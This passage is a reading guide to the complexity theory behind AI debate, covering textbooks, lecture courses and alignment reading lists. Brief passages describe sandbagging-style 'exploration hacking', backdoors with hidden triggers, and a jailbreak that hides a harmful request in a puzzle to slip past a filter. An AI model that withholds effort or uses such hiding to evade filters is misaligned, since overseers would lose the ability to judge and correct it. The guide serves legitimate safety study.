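Goldreich presents the last of these as comparing the work of finding the truth with the work of convincing a lazy person of it. It is the closest to what debate researchers want, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues demand much more, since their honest debater's time is only slightly more than proportional to T. The first resembles the case of an AI system that has kept a record of how it reached its answer. Goldreich points out that in cryptography the written proof is often just the transcript of the computation that produced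 the claim.

The proof that IP = PSPACE shows why these requirements matter. Arora and Barak observe that the prover in the standard protocol must *count* a formula's solutions to prove that it has none, which seems much harder than deciding whether any exist. Their 2007 draft lists as open the question of whether a weaker prover would suffice.

They also consider what would follow if small circuits could solve every problem in PSPACE. The prover could then send the verifier a circuit that plays the prover's part, and the verifier could run the protocol with the circuit instead. The verifier wouldn't have to trust the circuit, because no prover can defend a false claim except with small probability. PSPACE would therefore equal MA, the class that Barnes and Christiano fear debate is limited to when debaters run in polynomial time.

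Their section on program checking applies the same idea to software. A checker tests whether a program's answer on one input is right by running the program on other inputs. For graph non-isomorphism, the checker acts as the verifier in the usual protocol and treats the program as the prover. This shows only that the program's answer on that input is right, not that the program is right in general, and a judge in a debate wants much the same assurance about the answer being debated.

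#### Zero-knowledge and doubly-efficient proofs

Chapter 4 of Goldreich's *Foundations of Cryptography* gives the full treatment of zero-knowledge, and his primer refers readers there for details it simplifies. One such detail is that the definition must allow the verifier to start with extra information, such as a record of earlier runs. This ensures that a protocol still reveals nothing when people run it several times in a row.

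The primer's main example is a proof that two graphs *are* isomorphic that keeps the relabelling secret. The prover shuffles one graph and sends the result. The verifier picks one of the two originals at random, and the prover shows how the shuffled graph matches it. If the originals are not isomorphic, the prover fails half the time. Someone who doesn't know the relabelling could produce a convincing transcript by choosing the verifier's pick first and then shuffling that graph, so the transcript can't contain any knowledge of the relabelling. Debate readers can learn from this how to prove that one party gains nothing, but they won't need it for the three main theory papers.

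Goldreich's 90-page survey, *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (2018), is more useful for debate research. It begins with two simple protocols for proving that a graph contains no set of t vertices that are all connected to each other. It then gives a nearly complete account of GKR, somewhat different from the original presentation. According to the abstract, it gives only an overview of a 2016 protocol by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum. That protocol handles polynomial-time computations that use little memory, the setting in which Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare debate with a single prover. Thaler's chapter is a gentler introduction to GKR, but the survey is a better source for following that comparison.

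### Several provers and PCPs

MIP is the class of problems that have a multi-prover interactive proof, in which the provers can't communicate once the questions begin. Arora and Barak state the theorem of Babai, Fortnow and Lund that MIP = NEXP, and leave the proof that every problem in MIP is in NEXP as an exercise. Another exercise is to show that two provers can prove anything that a polynomial number of provers can. The hint is to let one prover answer for all of them, and to check its answers against those of the second prover, which plays one of them chosen at random.

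The theorem is the closest standard result to the claim that cross-examination raises debate to NEXP. In both, the verifier needs to know that an answer depends only on the question, not on what else the party has heard. Arora and Barak point out that such answers form a fixed table of the provers' answers to every possible question. The table may be exponentially long, but the verifier reads only a few entries.

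That leads to PCPs. In a probabilistically checkable proof, the prover writes down a fixed string, and the verifier tosses some coins to decide which places to read. PCP(r, q) is the class of problems for which about r coins and q places are enough. In this notation, MIP = NEXP becomes NEXP = PCP(poly, poly), where both numbers may grow polynomially with the input. The PCP theorem is the corresponding result for NP:

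NP = PCP(O(log n), O(1)).

The number of places read is constant, however long the proof is. The number of coins is small enough to keep the proof to polynomial length. For an input of 1,000 bits, 30 coins can select among only about a billion places.

Suppose Alice's proof is an ordinary written-out colouring of a map with 2^100 countries, and it is correct except at one border. A verifier who checks a few random borders will almost certainly miss the error. A PCP therefore encodes the solution so that any false proof is wrong in many places. One code that Arora and Barak use lists, for every subset of the solution's bits, whether their sum is odd or even. For the solution 101, the list has eight entries. Changing the last bit to 0 changes the four entries whose subsets contain that bit, so a verifier who reads one random entry has a 50% chance of picking one that changed.

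Debate doesn't need the code, because Bob can name the faulty border. But Bob has to find that border first, whereas a PCP verifier can check the encoded proof without help.

The list of sums doubles in length with every extra bit of the solution, so this method proves only a weaker version of the PCP theorem, in which the proof being checked is exponentially long. Both books prove that version in full. Arora and Barak complete the proof of the PCP theorem itself in Chapter 22, and Goldreich's primer gives overviews of two proofs.

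Arora and Barak are better for a first reading on both proofs with several provers and PCPs. Goldreich's primer has no section on several provers. On PCPs, Arora and Barak begin by explaining the theorem in two ways, as a fact about checking proofs and as a fact about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Readers interested in debate can stop there, before the proof. Goldreich's chapter is a good second account, particularly of the trade-off between the number of bits a verifier reads and its confidence in the result, and readers can follow it without his earlier chapters.

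### Exercises, drafts and errors

| | Arora and Barak | Goldreich |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 579 pages | 606 pages, nearly a quarter of them appendices |
| Background | Some comfort with proofs | Some comfort with proofs and algorithms |
| Exercises | More than 300, with hints for some | Hundreds |
| Free versions | Drafts of all chapters | Drafts of the book; the primer |
| Full proof of the PCP theorem | Yes | Overviews in the primer |
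| Several provers | Section 8.5 | No section in the primer |

One of Arora and Barak's best exercises for beginners asks for a two-message proof that a number is not a square modulo m. For example, the non-zero squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4, so 3 is not a square. The method of the unmarked cups works again, but the reader must work out how to disguise the numbers. Another exercise is to prove the basic facts about IP that Chapter 8 states without proof, including that IP lies within PSPACE. Arora and Barak ask teachers not to put solutions online, so people studying alone must rely on the hints.

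The book's main weakness is its errors. In *Computational Complexity*, a review for the Mathematical Association of America, Harkleroad (2009) praises the book's structure, range and attention to underlying ideas, but finds so many mistakes that they undermine its credibility. One is a version of Fermat's little theorem that claims x^φ(n) = 1 modulo n for every x from 1 to n − 1, where φ(n) counts the numbers up to n that share no factor with n. This fails for n = 4 and x = 2, where the result is 0. Harkleroad also mentions a wrong formula for the inverse of a matrix, and points out that Arora and Barak give the functions from a set to itself as an example of a group without requiring the functions to be invertible.

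Most of his examples concern background mathematics, and few of them affect what debate readers need. The faulty version of Fermat's theorem, for example, is correct modulo a prime, which is the setting interactive proofs usually use. The 2007 draft of Chapter 8 has errors that matter more to a beginner. In the definition of a proof system without randomness, the soundness condition has a 1 where there should be a 0, so the verifier accepts false claims. In the section on several provers, "the prover" rather than the verifier at one point questions the second prover. Anyone using the free text should choose the later complete draft where possible and check the definitions against Goldreich's primer. Theorem numbers differ between versions. For example, IP = PSPACE is Theorem 8.17 in the 2007 draft and 8.19 in the later one.

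Readers who want an overview before starting either textbook can try Wigderson's *Mathematics and Computation* (2019), which is also free on his website. It surveys the whole field and its links to mathematics, and one chapter covers interactive proofs, zero-knowledge and PCPs. Wigderson mostly explains results and why they matter, and refers readers elsewhere for the proofs. Readers can therefore use his book to understand why IP = PSPACE surprised people, but they will need another source to learn how to prove it.

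## Learning from university courses and lecture notes

In a university course, a teacher has fitted the subject into one term and already decided what to skip and when to move on, which textbook readers have to decide for themselves. Problem sets show students whether they can use a definition or only recognise it. The instructors of Columbia University's *COMS E6261* (2026), a seminar on cryptography and AI, let students use AI systems to help them understand papers, but warn that people learn to do research by struggling with hard material.

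People who aren't enrolled in a course get less out of it than students who are, because nobody marks their answers. They also need to choose a course carefully, since some reach interactive proofs in the first lecture and others in the nineteenth.

### Complexity theory courses

Ryan Williams's graduate course at MIT, 18.405, began on 3 February 2026. The schedule, which he calls a rough plan, put interactive proofs on 21 April, eleven weeks into the course, and IP = PSPACE on 23 April. The formal prerequisite is an introductory course on the theory of computation, but Williams waived it for anyone ready to learn the material along the way. Students had four problem sets, a midterm exam and a final project.

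Eighteen lectures come before the one on interactive proofs. A reader studying debate needs about seven of them: the opening review of P, NP and PSPACE, and the lectures on oracle machines, the polynomial hierarchy, relativisation, basic circuits, randomised algorithms and counting problems. Most of the others cover logarithmic memory, trade-offs between time and memory, and pseudorandom generators. The schedule doesn't list TQBF or alternation by name, so Sipser's sections on them are still worth reading.

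Another lecture, on 19 March, covered a proof that the second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains every problem that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. This means that a debate with two statements can replace the judge's coin tosses. Suppose an algorithm tosses 100 coins and gives the wrong answer at most one time in a million, and Alice claims that the right answer is yes.

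1. Alice lists six patterns, each of which specifies some of the 100 coins to turn over.
2. Bob names a result for all 100 coins.
3. The judge applies each pattern to Bob's result and runs the algorithm on the six outcomes. Alice wins if at least one run gives yes.

If the right answer is yes, Alice can choose her six patterns at random. Any result Bob might name then defeats all six with a probability of at most 10^-36. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 possible results, so the chance that any of them does so is at most about one in a million. If the right answer is no, each pattern saves Alice from at most one result in a million, and Bob almost always wins by naming a result at random. Unlike the debaters in Irving and colleagues' Theorem 1, neither side has to do any hard computing.

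Williams scheduled Toda's theorem for the week before interactive proofs. It states that an algorithm with an oracle for counting problems can solve everything in the polynomial hierarchy. A prover can replace that oracle by proving each count with the sum-check protocol, so one prover can replace both debaters in any debate of fixed length if the judge doesn't rely on a human oracle. IP = PSPACE extends this to longer debates. Williams teaches an alternative proof of IP = PSPACE from his own notes, so it probably won't match Arora and Barak's.

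For alternation, UW-Madison's *CS 710* (2017) is a better choice. It covers relativisation in lecture 5 and alternation in lecture 6, and later lectures compare alternation with randomness and with counting. Lecture 21 covers interactive proofs and lecture 22 covers arithmetisation. Many of the lectures have free notes.

Readers who prefer videos can try *15-855* (2017), Ryan O'Donnell's graduate course at Carnegie Mellon. The recordings are on YouTube, and his handwritten notes and the homework are in a single file. O'Donnell treats Arora and Barak's chapters on P, NP and memory as review for the first lecture, so readers new to PSPACE should read them first. According to Class Central, an online course directory, his lecture on IP = PSPACE lasts 79 minutes and accompanies Sections 8.3 and 8.4 of their book. The University of Waterloo's *Additional Useful Resources* lists more than a dozen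 other courses, as well as lecture notes by Luca Trevisan that teachers of complexity theory often assign.

### Courses on proof systems

MIT's *6.5630 Adv Topics in Cryptography*, which Kalai taught in autumn 2023, reaches the relevant material much faster. She covers interactive proofs and sum-check in the first lecture, doubly-efficient proofs in the second and IP = PSPACE in the third.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Advanced Topics in Cryptography* (2023) lists a course on the foundations of cryptography as a prerequisite, but Kalai told her class that people without that background would be fine and that the first part uses no cryptography. She recommended reading the assigned sections of Thaler before each lecture and rereading them afterwards. Readers interested in debate can stop when she defines PCPs in the fifth session, because most of the rest is about using cryptography to make proofs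 short and non-interactive.

#### IP = PSPACE from GKR

Kalai proves the harder direction of IP = PSPACE, that PSPACE is contained in IP, using the GKR protocol. This proof avoids quantifiers and repeatedly lowering the degree of polynomials, so it suits someone who has just read Thaler's chapter on GKR.

A machine with 2^28 configurations, slightly more than the 20-cell machine used to explain Sipser's proof has, can be described by a table with a row and a column for every configuration. An entry is 1 if the machine goes from the row's configuration to the column's in one step, and 0 otherwise. A halted machine stays where it is. Squaring this table as a matrix shows which configurations are two steps apart. Squaring it again covers four steps, and 28 squarings cover 2^28 steps, which is enough for the machine to finish.

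Each entry of a squared table is a sum of 2^28 products. A circuit can compute the products in one layer and add them in pairs over another 28, so each squaring takes 29 layers and all 28 squarings take 812. The prover has to evaluate the whole circuit, which is impractical because the widest layers have 2^84 gates. The GKR verifier's work depends mainly on the number of layers and only on a power of the logarithm of the number of gates. For a machine with f memory cells, the number of layers grows with f² and that logarithm grows with f, so the verifier needs only polynomial time.

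#### Watching the lectures

The students' questions are a good reason to watch the recordings. One student asks what is special about polynomials. Kalai answers that a low-degree polynomial that is wrong anywhere is wrong almost everywhere, which makes lies easy to catch, and that many problems can be turned into polynomials. Another student asks which quantities the verifier's running time is polynomial in, a detail that textbooks often leave implicit. For sum-check, the running time is polynomial in the number of variables, the degree, the number of values each variable can take in the sum, and the logarithm of the field size.

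People who read the transcript instead will find some mistakes. At one point it names the verifier, rather than the prover, as the party that can be all-powerful, and it misspells Thaler's name as "Taylor".

#### Three versions of the sum-check notes

Kalai and other MIT staff have also written notes on sum-check for two broader cryptography courses, 6.5610 and 6.5620. The notes for three lectures between April 2025 and April 2026 share much of their text but explain soundness differently.

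In *The Power of Interactive Proof Systems*, Kalai (2025) gives what she calls only a high-level idea of the proof. Like Thaler's second proof, it adds up the risk over the rounds.

MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) has a more formal proof and a worked example, but both could mislead a beginner. The proof describes the verifier as detecting a false polynomial in the round when the prover sends it, but a false polynomial can pass that round, and the verifier may not detect the problem until the final check.

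The example uses the polynomial x1 + x2 modulo 7. The prover correctly claims that the polynomial's values at the four 0/1 inputs add up to 4. The prover answers honestly in the first round, lies in the second and fails the final check. But soundness is about false claims, and a prover with a true claim has no reason to lie.

Readers can fix the example by having the prover claim 5. If the prover sends 3X + 1 and then 2X, and the verifier picks the points 5 and 3, both messages pass their round checks and only the final check fails.

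Debate researchers will learn most from *Lecture 20* (Kalai, 2025) because it begins explaining GKR with a simple protocol that doesn't work. The prover claims that a circuit has a certain output. The verifier asks for the values of the two gates that feed into the output gate and checks that they are consistent with the claimed output. If that output is false, at least one of these values must be false too. The verifier picks one of the two gates at random and repeats the process until it reaches the inputs, which it can check itself.

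With 20 layers, the verifier may have to guess right 20 times, so it may catch a lie only about once in a million attempts. Adding an opponent, Bob, who knows the gate values turns this protocol into a debate. Bob names a false gate at every layer, so the verifier no longer has to guess. GKR removes the need for Bob by encoding each layer as a polynomial.

All three sets of notes carry a warning that they are rough drafts. At one point each cites Shamir's paper on secret sharing instead of his paper on IP = PSPACE. They also differ on the prover's running time in Shamir's protocol for a computation with T steps and memory S. Two give 2^(S log S), but *Lecture 20* gives 2^(S log T). The second bound fits Sipser's construction better, since each of its log T halvings adds a number of variables proportional to S.

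Machine learning researchers who need to revise the basics can use the review handouts and videos on probability, complexity and reductions that MIT (2025) provides for its course 6.5620.

#### Princeton and Georgia Tech

Lombardi's spring 2025 course at Princeton, *Cryptographic Proof Systems*, is mainly about zero-knowledge and very short proofs, so it is less useful for debate than Kalai's course. He refers students to Kalai's 2023 notes and to notes from his own 2019 course on zero-knowledge. His more general course, *Advanced Cryptography*, also covers GKR in parts of two lectures.

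Georgia Tech is teaching CS 8803, a course on cryptographic proofs and secure computation, in autumn 2026. After three lectures on pseudorandomness and commitments, the fourth covers graph non-isomorphism, then the definition of an interactive proof, then sum-check. The reading for that lecture is Sections 4.1 to 4.3 of Thaler. GKR comes in the second half of October. The schedule has six homework deadlines, and the instructors plan to post notes after each lecture, so readers can follow along.

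### Courses that combine cryptography and machine learning

Machine learning researchers are most likely to meet the prerequisites for MIT's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (6.S976, 2026), which are algorithms and introductory machine learning. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent interactive proofs, teaches the course with Vinod Vaikuntanathan. Two early lectures cover basic cryptography, and the ninth, on 5 March, introduces interactive proofs and zero-knowledge. The tenth covers verifying a property of a whole model, such as whether it is nearly as accurate as the best possible one, and the next two cover verifying individual answers.

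#### Models that prove their own answers

A diagnostic model that is right 99% of the time may still be wrong about a particular patient. In *Self-Proving Models*, Paradise (2026) teaches a method he developed with Amit, Goldwasser and Rothblum to address this problem. The model answers a question and then acts as the prover, trying to convince a verifier that its answer is right.

The definition of a self-proving model combines a worst-case guarantee for the verifier with an average-case guarantee for the model. The verifier must be sound on every input, meaning that it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most δ, whatever the prover does. The model is self-proving with error ε if it convinces the verifier with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs drawn from some distribution.

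Paradise sets an exercise to show that such a model answers correctly with probability at least 1 − δ − ε. The verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − ε and accepts a wrong answer with probability at most δ, so subtracting δ from 1 − ε gives a lower bound on the probability that the answer is right.

His main example is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 92 and 78, the model outputs 2, with the numbers −11 and 13 as a proof. The verifier checks that 2 divides both 92 and 78, and that −11 × 92 + 13 × 78 = 2. Any common divisor of 92 and 78 also divides this sum, so none can be larger than 2. The verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so δ is 0. The proof is a single message, so it is an NP proof, with no back-and-forth between the model and the verifier.

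Paradise describes two training methods. In transcript learning, an honest prover produces conversations that the verifier accepts, and the model learns to imitate them token by token. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model generates its own conversations and learns from those the verifier accepts, so it doesn't need an honest prover to copy. His convergence theorem for the first method assumes that the training objective is concave, which is not generally true of neural networks.

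The team tested transcript learning on small GPT models:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

With plain transcript learning, the model gave the right answer but failed to prove it in more than a third of cases. The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder. Here the remainders are 14, 8, 6 and 2, and working backwards through the divisions gives −11 and 13, so a model that writes out the steps has much less to guess. Like the model without intermediate steps, a debater could know the right answer but be unable to defend it.

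#### Where debate comes in

Paradise discusses debate as related work, including Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version. Self-proving models need a verifier already shown to be sound for the task, whereas debate is meant for questions where people can rely only on human judgement. Paradise also points out that sound verifiers are rare in practice. Since 2024, researchers have trained language models with methods closely related to his second one, mostly using checks that nobody has proved sound.

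He also covers prover-verifier games, in which both sides are neural networks. In a simple version of the game, an equilibrium guarantees completeness and soundness if the verifier commits to its strategy first, but not if the prover goes first or both choose at once. For example, if the prover sends nonsense and the verifier ignores it, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this can be an equilibrium even though the prover proves nothing. This is good preparation for *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, where the order in which Alice and Bob commit also matters.

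In MIT's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026), the March lectures on verification are a better place to look for debate than the two April lectures on alignment. The course description mentions debate protocols, but the schedule doesn't mention them for either alignment lecture. In the opening slides, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan list debate alongside interactive proofs as a tool for verification. Their questions about alignment concern jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. They argue that, under cryptographic assumptions, a fast external filter can't block every harmful prompt, because a user can hide the request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't.

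Columbia's seminar is the only one of these courses with a scheduled presentation specifically on debate. It was one of three student presentations on 16 April 2026, in a session of less than two hours. The prerequisite is an introductory cryptography course or two advanced theory courses, though the instructors can make exceptions and care most about comfort with rigorous definitions and proofs. An instructor gave a crash course on proofs on 26 February, and a student presented self-proving models on 9 April. Students give most of the lectures, so the seminar is more useful to outsiders as a reading list than as a first explanation.

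### Which notes to trust

None of the notes is as polished as a good textbook, and students wrote many of them as coursework. Such notes can be clear, but their definitions and formulas are worth checking against a book. Students in 6.S976 have a strong incentive to be careful, because the notes count for 20% of their grade and the instructors ask for high quality. Kalai offered her students her own notes to work from.

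| Course | Where interactive proofs come in | Notes | Other material |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT 18.405 | Lecture 19 | By the instructor | Schedule with Arora and Barak chapters |
| UW-Madison CS 710 | Lecture 21 | For many lectures | – |
| *15-855* | IP = PSPACE in lecture 17 | Handwritten, by the instructor | Videos, homework |
| MIT 6.5630 | Lecture 1 | By students | Videos, transcripts, one problem set |
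| MIT 6.5610 | Sum-check in lecture 15 (2026) | By staff, marked as rough drafts | – |
| Lombardi's Princeton course | Not listed | By students | Links to earlier notes |
| Georgia Tech CS 8803 | Lecture 4 | Due after each lecture | Schedule with readings |
| MIT 6.S976 | Lecture 9 | By students in groups of two or three | Slides |
| Columbia University COMS E6261 | Lecture 6 | Mostly slides | Reading list |

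## Starting from the alignment papers

Most university courses take a term, so someone who wants to work on debate may prefer to start with a debate paper and look up whatever they don't understand. The best argument for this is that the proofs use little of the standard theory. A reader who begins with a book on interactive proofs may spend weeks on arithmetisation and the sum-check protocol before reaching IP = PSPACE, which none of the three main theory papers uses in a proof. If they start with Irving and colleagues' paper instead, they soon find that they need TQBF and can go straight to it.

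Books on interactive proofs also leave out much of what the newest paper uses. The soundness proof in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* depends on online gradient descent, which machine learning researchers are more likely to know than complexity theorists are. Machine learning researchers may find parts of that long proof easier than the two-sentence proof from 2018.

Reading a paper first also helps show why parts of the theory matter. For example, someone who already knows about obfuscated arguments will recognise the problem addressed by Goldreich's three ways of limiting the honest prover, which can otherwise seem like minor details.

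### The Alignment Project's reading suggestions

The Alignment Project is a fund of more than £15 million for research on AI alignment and control. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of the project's research agenda, nine problem areas each come with suggested reading:

- Better debate protocols: Buhl and colleagues' 2025 account of how debate could support an argument that an AI system is safe, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The earlier work listed is by Irving and colleagues, Barnes and Christiano, Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and Brown-Cohen and Irving. A 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues covers recursive reward modelling, a broader approach in which AI systems help people to evaluate other AI systems.
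- Independence of evidence, or how to tell whether several pieces of evidence really come from one source: the prover-estimator paper, and a 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues on a Bayesian approach to oversight.
- Prover-verifier games: Hammond and Adam-Day, then 2024 papers by Kirchner and colleagues and by Amit and colleagues. The second of these is the work on self-proving models that Paradise teaches.
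- Small circuits that call on heuristic functions, a way to model AI systems that people only partly understand: the prover-estimator paper, two 2022 papers by Dwork and colleagues, and a possible application by Irving and colleagues from 2025.
- Provable honesty, as a weaker goal than provable correctness: the prover-estimator paper, Amit and colleagues, and a 2024 piece by Neyman.
- Unexploitable search, which aims to stop an AI system from choosing among equally good solutions in a way that serves a hidden goal: a 2025 piece by Pfau and Irving.
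- Backdoors, hidden triggers that change how a model behaves: Christiano and colleagues' 2024 paper, then three papers by Goldwasser and her co-authors.
- Heuristic arguments, which are informal but which a machine could still check: Hilton's 2024 overview, Christiano and colleagues' 2022 paper, and a 2025 piece by Neyman.
- New paradigms for alignment: Hilton again, with 2025 work by Appel and Kosoy and by Nayebi.

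The list contains no textbooks or lecture notes. The prover-estimator paper appears under four of the nine headings, although it requires more mathematics than any other main debate paper.

The page doesn't state its audience, but its wording suggests that it is mainly for theorists new to alignment. It explains "backdoor" and "exploration hacking" (a debater withholding its best answer so that training won't reinforce it), but not "circuit complexity" or "representation class". Complexity theorists already know the contents of Sipser and of Arora and Barak. Many machine learning researchers know about alignment but not this material, so the page's lack of textbooks is weak evidence that they can do without one.

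Some of the ten open problems on debate protocols are within reach of someone who has read only the papers. One is whether any factor can be removed from the bound on the size of the circuit that the estimator, Bob, needs. The bound has separate factors for the depth of the debate, the number of subclaims, the stability of the argument and the permitted error. A reader can start by finding where each factor enters the proof and looking for a wasteful step. Showing instead that the bound is already as good as possible means proving that every smaller circuit fails, which takes practice with techniques the paper doesn't teach.

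Another problem is how to bring counterarguments and cross-examination back into prover-estimator debate without also bringing back obfuscated arguments. The UK AI Security Institute asks whether techniques from multi-prover interactive proofs could help. The debate papers don't explain those techniques, so someone who has never studied them can't judge. Starting with the papers brings a newcomer to the open problems quickly, but they will need a book to work on some of them.

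### The Iliad Intensive's debate module

A short course can fill some of these gaps. Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel (2026) released *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* on 11 May, partly so that others could study them independently. The materials come from a month-long, full-time alignment course for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. The course has about twenty one-day modules, including one on debate, each with around six and a half hours of learning.

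The module begins with proof checkers. In formal mathematics, every line of a proof follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a program can check each one. This becomes impractical when the proof is exponentially long, and it doesn't suit tasks that depend on human judgement, which the course calls "semantic" rather than "syntactic". Debate replaces the full check with a few small ones.

To see how, suppose Alice claims to have a formal proof with 2^100 lines. She can't write it out, but Bob can say that line 900 is wrong. The judge asks one copy of Alice for line 900, and the copy replies with the line and says that it follows from lines 20 and 35. The judge then asks two more copies for those lines and checks the rule. Since the copies answer separately, they all have to read from one fixed proof, and Bob can name any bad step in it. The judge reads three lines, however long the proof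 is. (The judge also has to check that the last line is the claim itself.)

Students then see proofs that debate decides exactly the problems in PSPACE and that debate with cross-examination decides exactly those in NEXP. The NEXP upper bound is easiest to see in a simple version where only Alice answers questions. Her copies' answers form a fixed, exponentially long table, like the provers' answers in Arora and Barak's account of MIP. An exponential-time algorithm can check this table as a proposed solution by trying every objection Bob could raise, so the problem is in NEXP.

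Someone working only from the papers would have to collect these arguments from several places. Irving and colleagues prove only one direction of the PSPACE result, and Barnes and colleagues leave the NEXP proof to a separate document. The rest of the day covers obfuscated arguments, prover-estimator debate, and the UK AI Security Institute's debate-based safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) and its open problems. This is a lot for one day, and someone who first met PSPACE that morning could probably follow the proofs but not reproduce them.

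#### Prerequisites and exercises

The course's general prerequisites are deep learning, linear algebra, calculus, probability and statistics, information theory and "some theoretical computer science", but the organisers seem flexible. In the comments on *Announcing*, the post that introduced the programme, someone asked whether a physics degree and some coursework with proofs would be enough. The reply was "Yes sufficient! Claude can fill in the rest", followed by a smiley. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, can explain TQBF, but a beginner may not notice when an explanation skips a step in a proof.

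The materials include mathematical exercises with solutions, which would be an advantage over Sipser and over Arora and Barak for people studying alone. But Lang and colleagues are describing the whole course, and their examples of self-contained lecture notes are on singular learning theory and data attribution. Readers should check what the debate module contains before relying on it as their only source of practice.

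#### Feedback and later versions

Sixteen people attended in April 2026. Lang and colleagues report that participants generally liked the course, would recommend it and thought it hard to find anything similar elsewhere. They also acknowledge that the teaching was uneven and that the choice of topics didn't convince everyone. These are the organisers' own summaries of the whole month, so they give little indication of how well the debate day worked.

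Iliad scheduled more cohorts for the rest of 2026 and planned to add, remove and revise modules, eventually putting them on a maintained website. The team said it would link any significantly updated version from the original post, so readers should check there before using the April materials.

### General alignment courses

Far more people meet debate in a general course on AI safety, where it is one topic among many. *Scalable oversight*, the fourth unit of BlueDot's introductory alignment course, includes *AI safety via debate* among four core readings and allows 1 hour 40 minutes for all of them. That averages 25 minutes each, barely enough to read the debate paper's main argument and look at its experiment with handwritten digits. None of the unit's 20 titles, core or optional, is on complexity theory.

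MIT AI Alignment, a student group, runs a course that covers debate in the same week as weak-to-strong generalisation and AI control. It lists a self-paced introduction to neural networks, transformers and backpropagation as preparation. Participants have no assigned work between meetings, so they are unlikely to learn about quantifiers or PSPACE during the course.

Even a mathematical course may not help much. The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course at the University of Toronto that runs from September to December 2026, has no formal prerequisites. Its description mentions probability, learning theory, geometry, optimisation, game theory and logic, but not complexity theory. The three hours of lectures in the eighth week cover debate along with other approaches to overseeing stronger AI systems. The suggested reading includes the Iliad curriculum, where students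 can find the proofs.

These courses teach people enough to discuss whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, but not enough to judge the claims about PSPACE. A student who has finished the unit may not realise how much background the theory section assumes.

### Looking up one sentence

The abstract of the 2018 paper contains a good test of how far a newcomer can get by looking things up. Irving and colleagues write that "debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE given polynomial time judges", and add in brackets that direct judging answers only NP questions.

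"Polynomial time" is easy to look up, but "any question in PSPACE" is easy to misread, because PSPACE contains only infinite families of questions, like the versions of chess that allow boards of any size. Whether RSA-2048 is prime is a single question, and a program that always prints "no" answers it correctly. A reader who looks up PSPACE will find it defined in terms of memory, but may still think the sentence is about individual questions.

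The remark about NP is also confusing because, in the paper's own table, a judge who hears no statements can decide only problems in P, and one statement is needed to reach NP. So "direct judging" must mean that the judge hears one AI system's answer and its supporting evidence. This will puzzle a reader who has only heard that NP problems are hard and doesn't know that NP is about checking written proofs.

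The term "optimal play" causes the most trouble because it looks like ordinary English, so few readers would think to look it up. It refers to the assumption of unlimited computing power that failed in Barnes and Christiano's experiments.

The reader then has to find out why the claim is true. A search may lead to Drucker's slides, *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, which state the theorem in both directions and credit it to Chandra and Stockmeyer in 1976, so a newcomer can learn that the result is decades older than AI safety research. But the slides are for people who already know that a "language" is the set of inputs for which the answer is yes, and they soon move on to debates that a verifier checks by reading only a few places.

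The reader may also find *Proofs, Games, and Alternation*, lecture notes by Barrington and Maciel (2000) that introduce alternation in terms of games. These are close to what the reader wants, but they come after ten other lectures in a basic course. The paper's own citation leads to Sipser's Theorem 8.9, whose proof refers back to the previous chapter.

A reader might understand what the sentence claims in an afternoon, but checking it requires most of the 80 or so pages of Sipser that a debate reader needs anyway. Starting with the paper saves time because the reader can skip the rest of the book, but a good reading guide would save the same time and also point out the problem with "optimal play".

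A newcomer can also look up too much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention in their introduction that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem fail in the presence of an oracle, and cite two papers from 1994. To see why the paper uses competing provers, a reader only needs to know what the two theorems state and what it means for them to fail. Learning to prove both might take a conscientious reader a month. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an overview of the paper's model and some extensions, is a better next step than the 1994 papers.

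## How much of the standard theory carries over to debate

Most courses on interactive proofs spend much of their time on polynomials, which they use to prove that IP = PSPACE. Irving argues that results proved this way don't apply when the verifier relies on human judgement. Kalai, whose MIT course begins with sum-check, has since co-written a paper that uses these methods to remove the need for a second debater. Whether a newcomer should spend weeks on polynomials depends largely on which of them is right.

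### Why human judgement causes a problem

Debate papers represent human judgement as an oracle. Irving concludes from this, as a rule of thumb, that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) quote the rule as the position of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team.

To see what goes wrong, suppose a contract has two optional clauses. Let x1 be 1 if the contract includes the first clause and 0 if not, and define x2 the same way for the second. The oracle h gives a lawyer's opinion of whether each version is fair. The lawyer objects only to the version with neither clause, so the prover correctly claims that three of the four versions are fair.

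These are the same values as for the formula "x1 or x2", so sum-check can proceed as it did for that formula. By the last step, the verifier has picked the random numbers 5 and 7 and needs the value at (5, 7). It could substitute these numbers into a formula, but the lawyer can't say whether the contract is fair when x1 is 5 and x2 is 7, because no such contract exists.

The verifier could instead calculate the value from the lawyer's opinions of the four real versions:

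24 × h(0, 0) − 30 × h(1, 0) − 28 × h(0, 1) + 35 × h(1, 1) = −23.

This is the right value, but it depends on all four opinions. With 100 optional clauses, the verifier would need 2^100 opinions. The prover could supply the value, but the verifier couldn't check it.

### No other protocol avoids the problem

No protocol works in general without these values. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) prove in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that, for almost every oracle, some problems in PSPACE have no interactive proof. Their proof is much shorter than the proof that IP = PSPACE, and it uses no polynomials.

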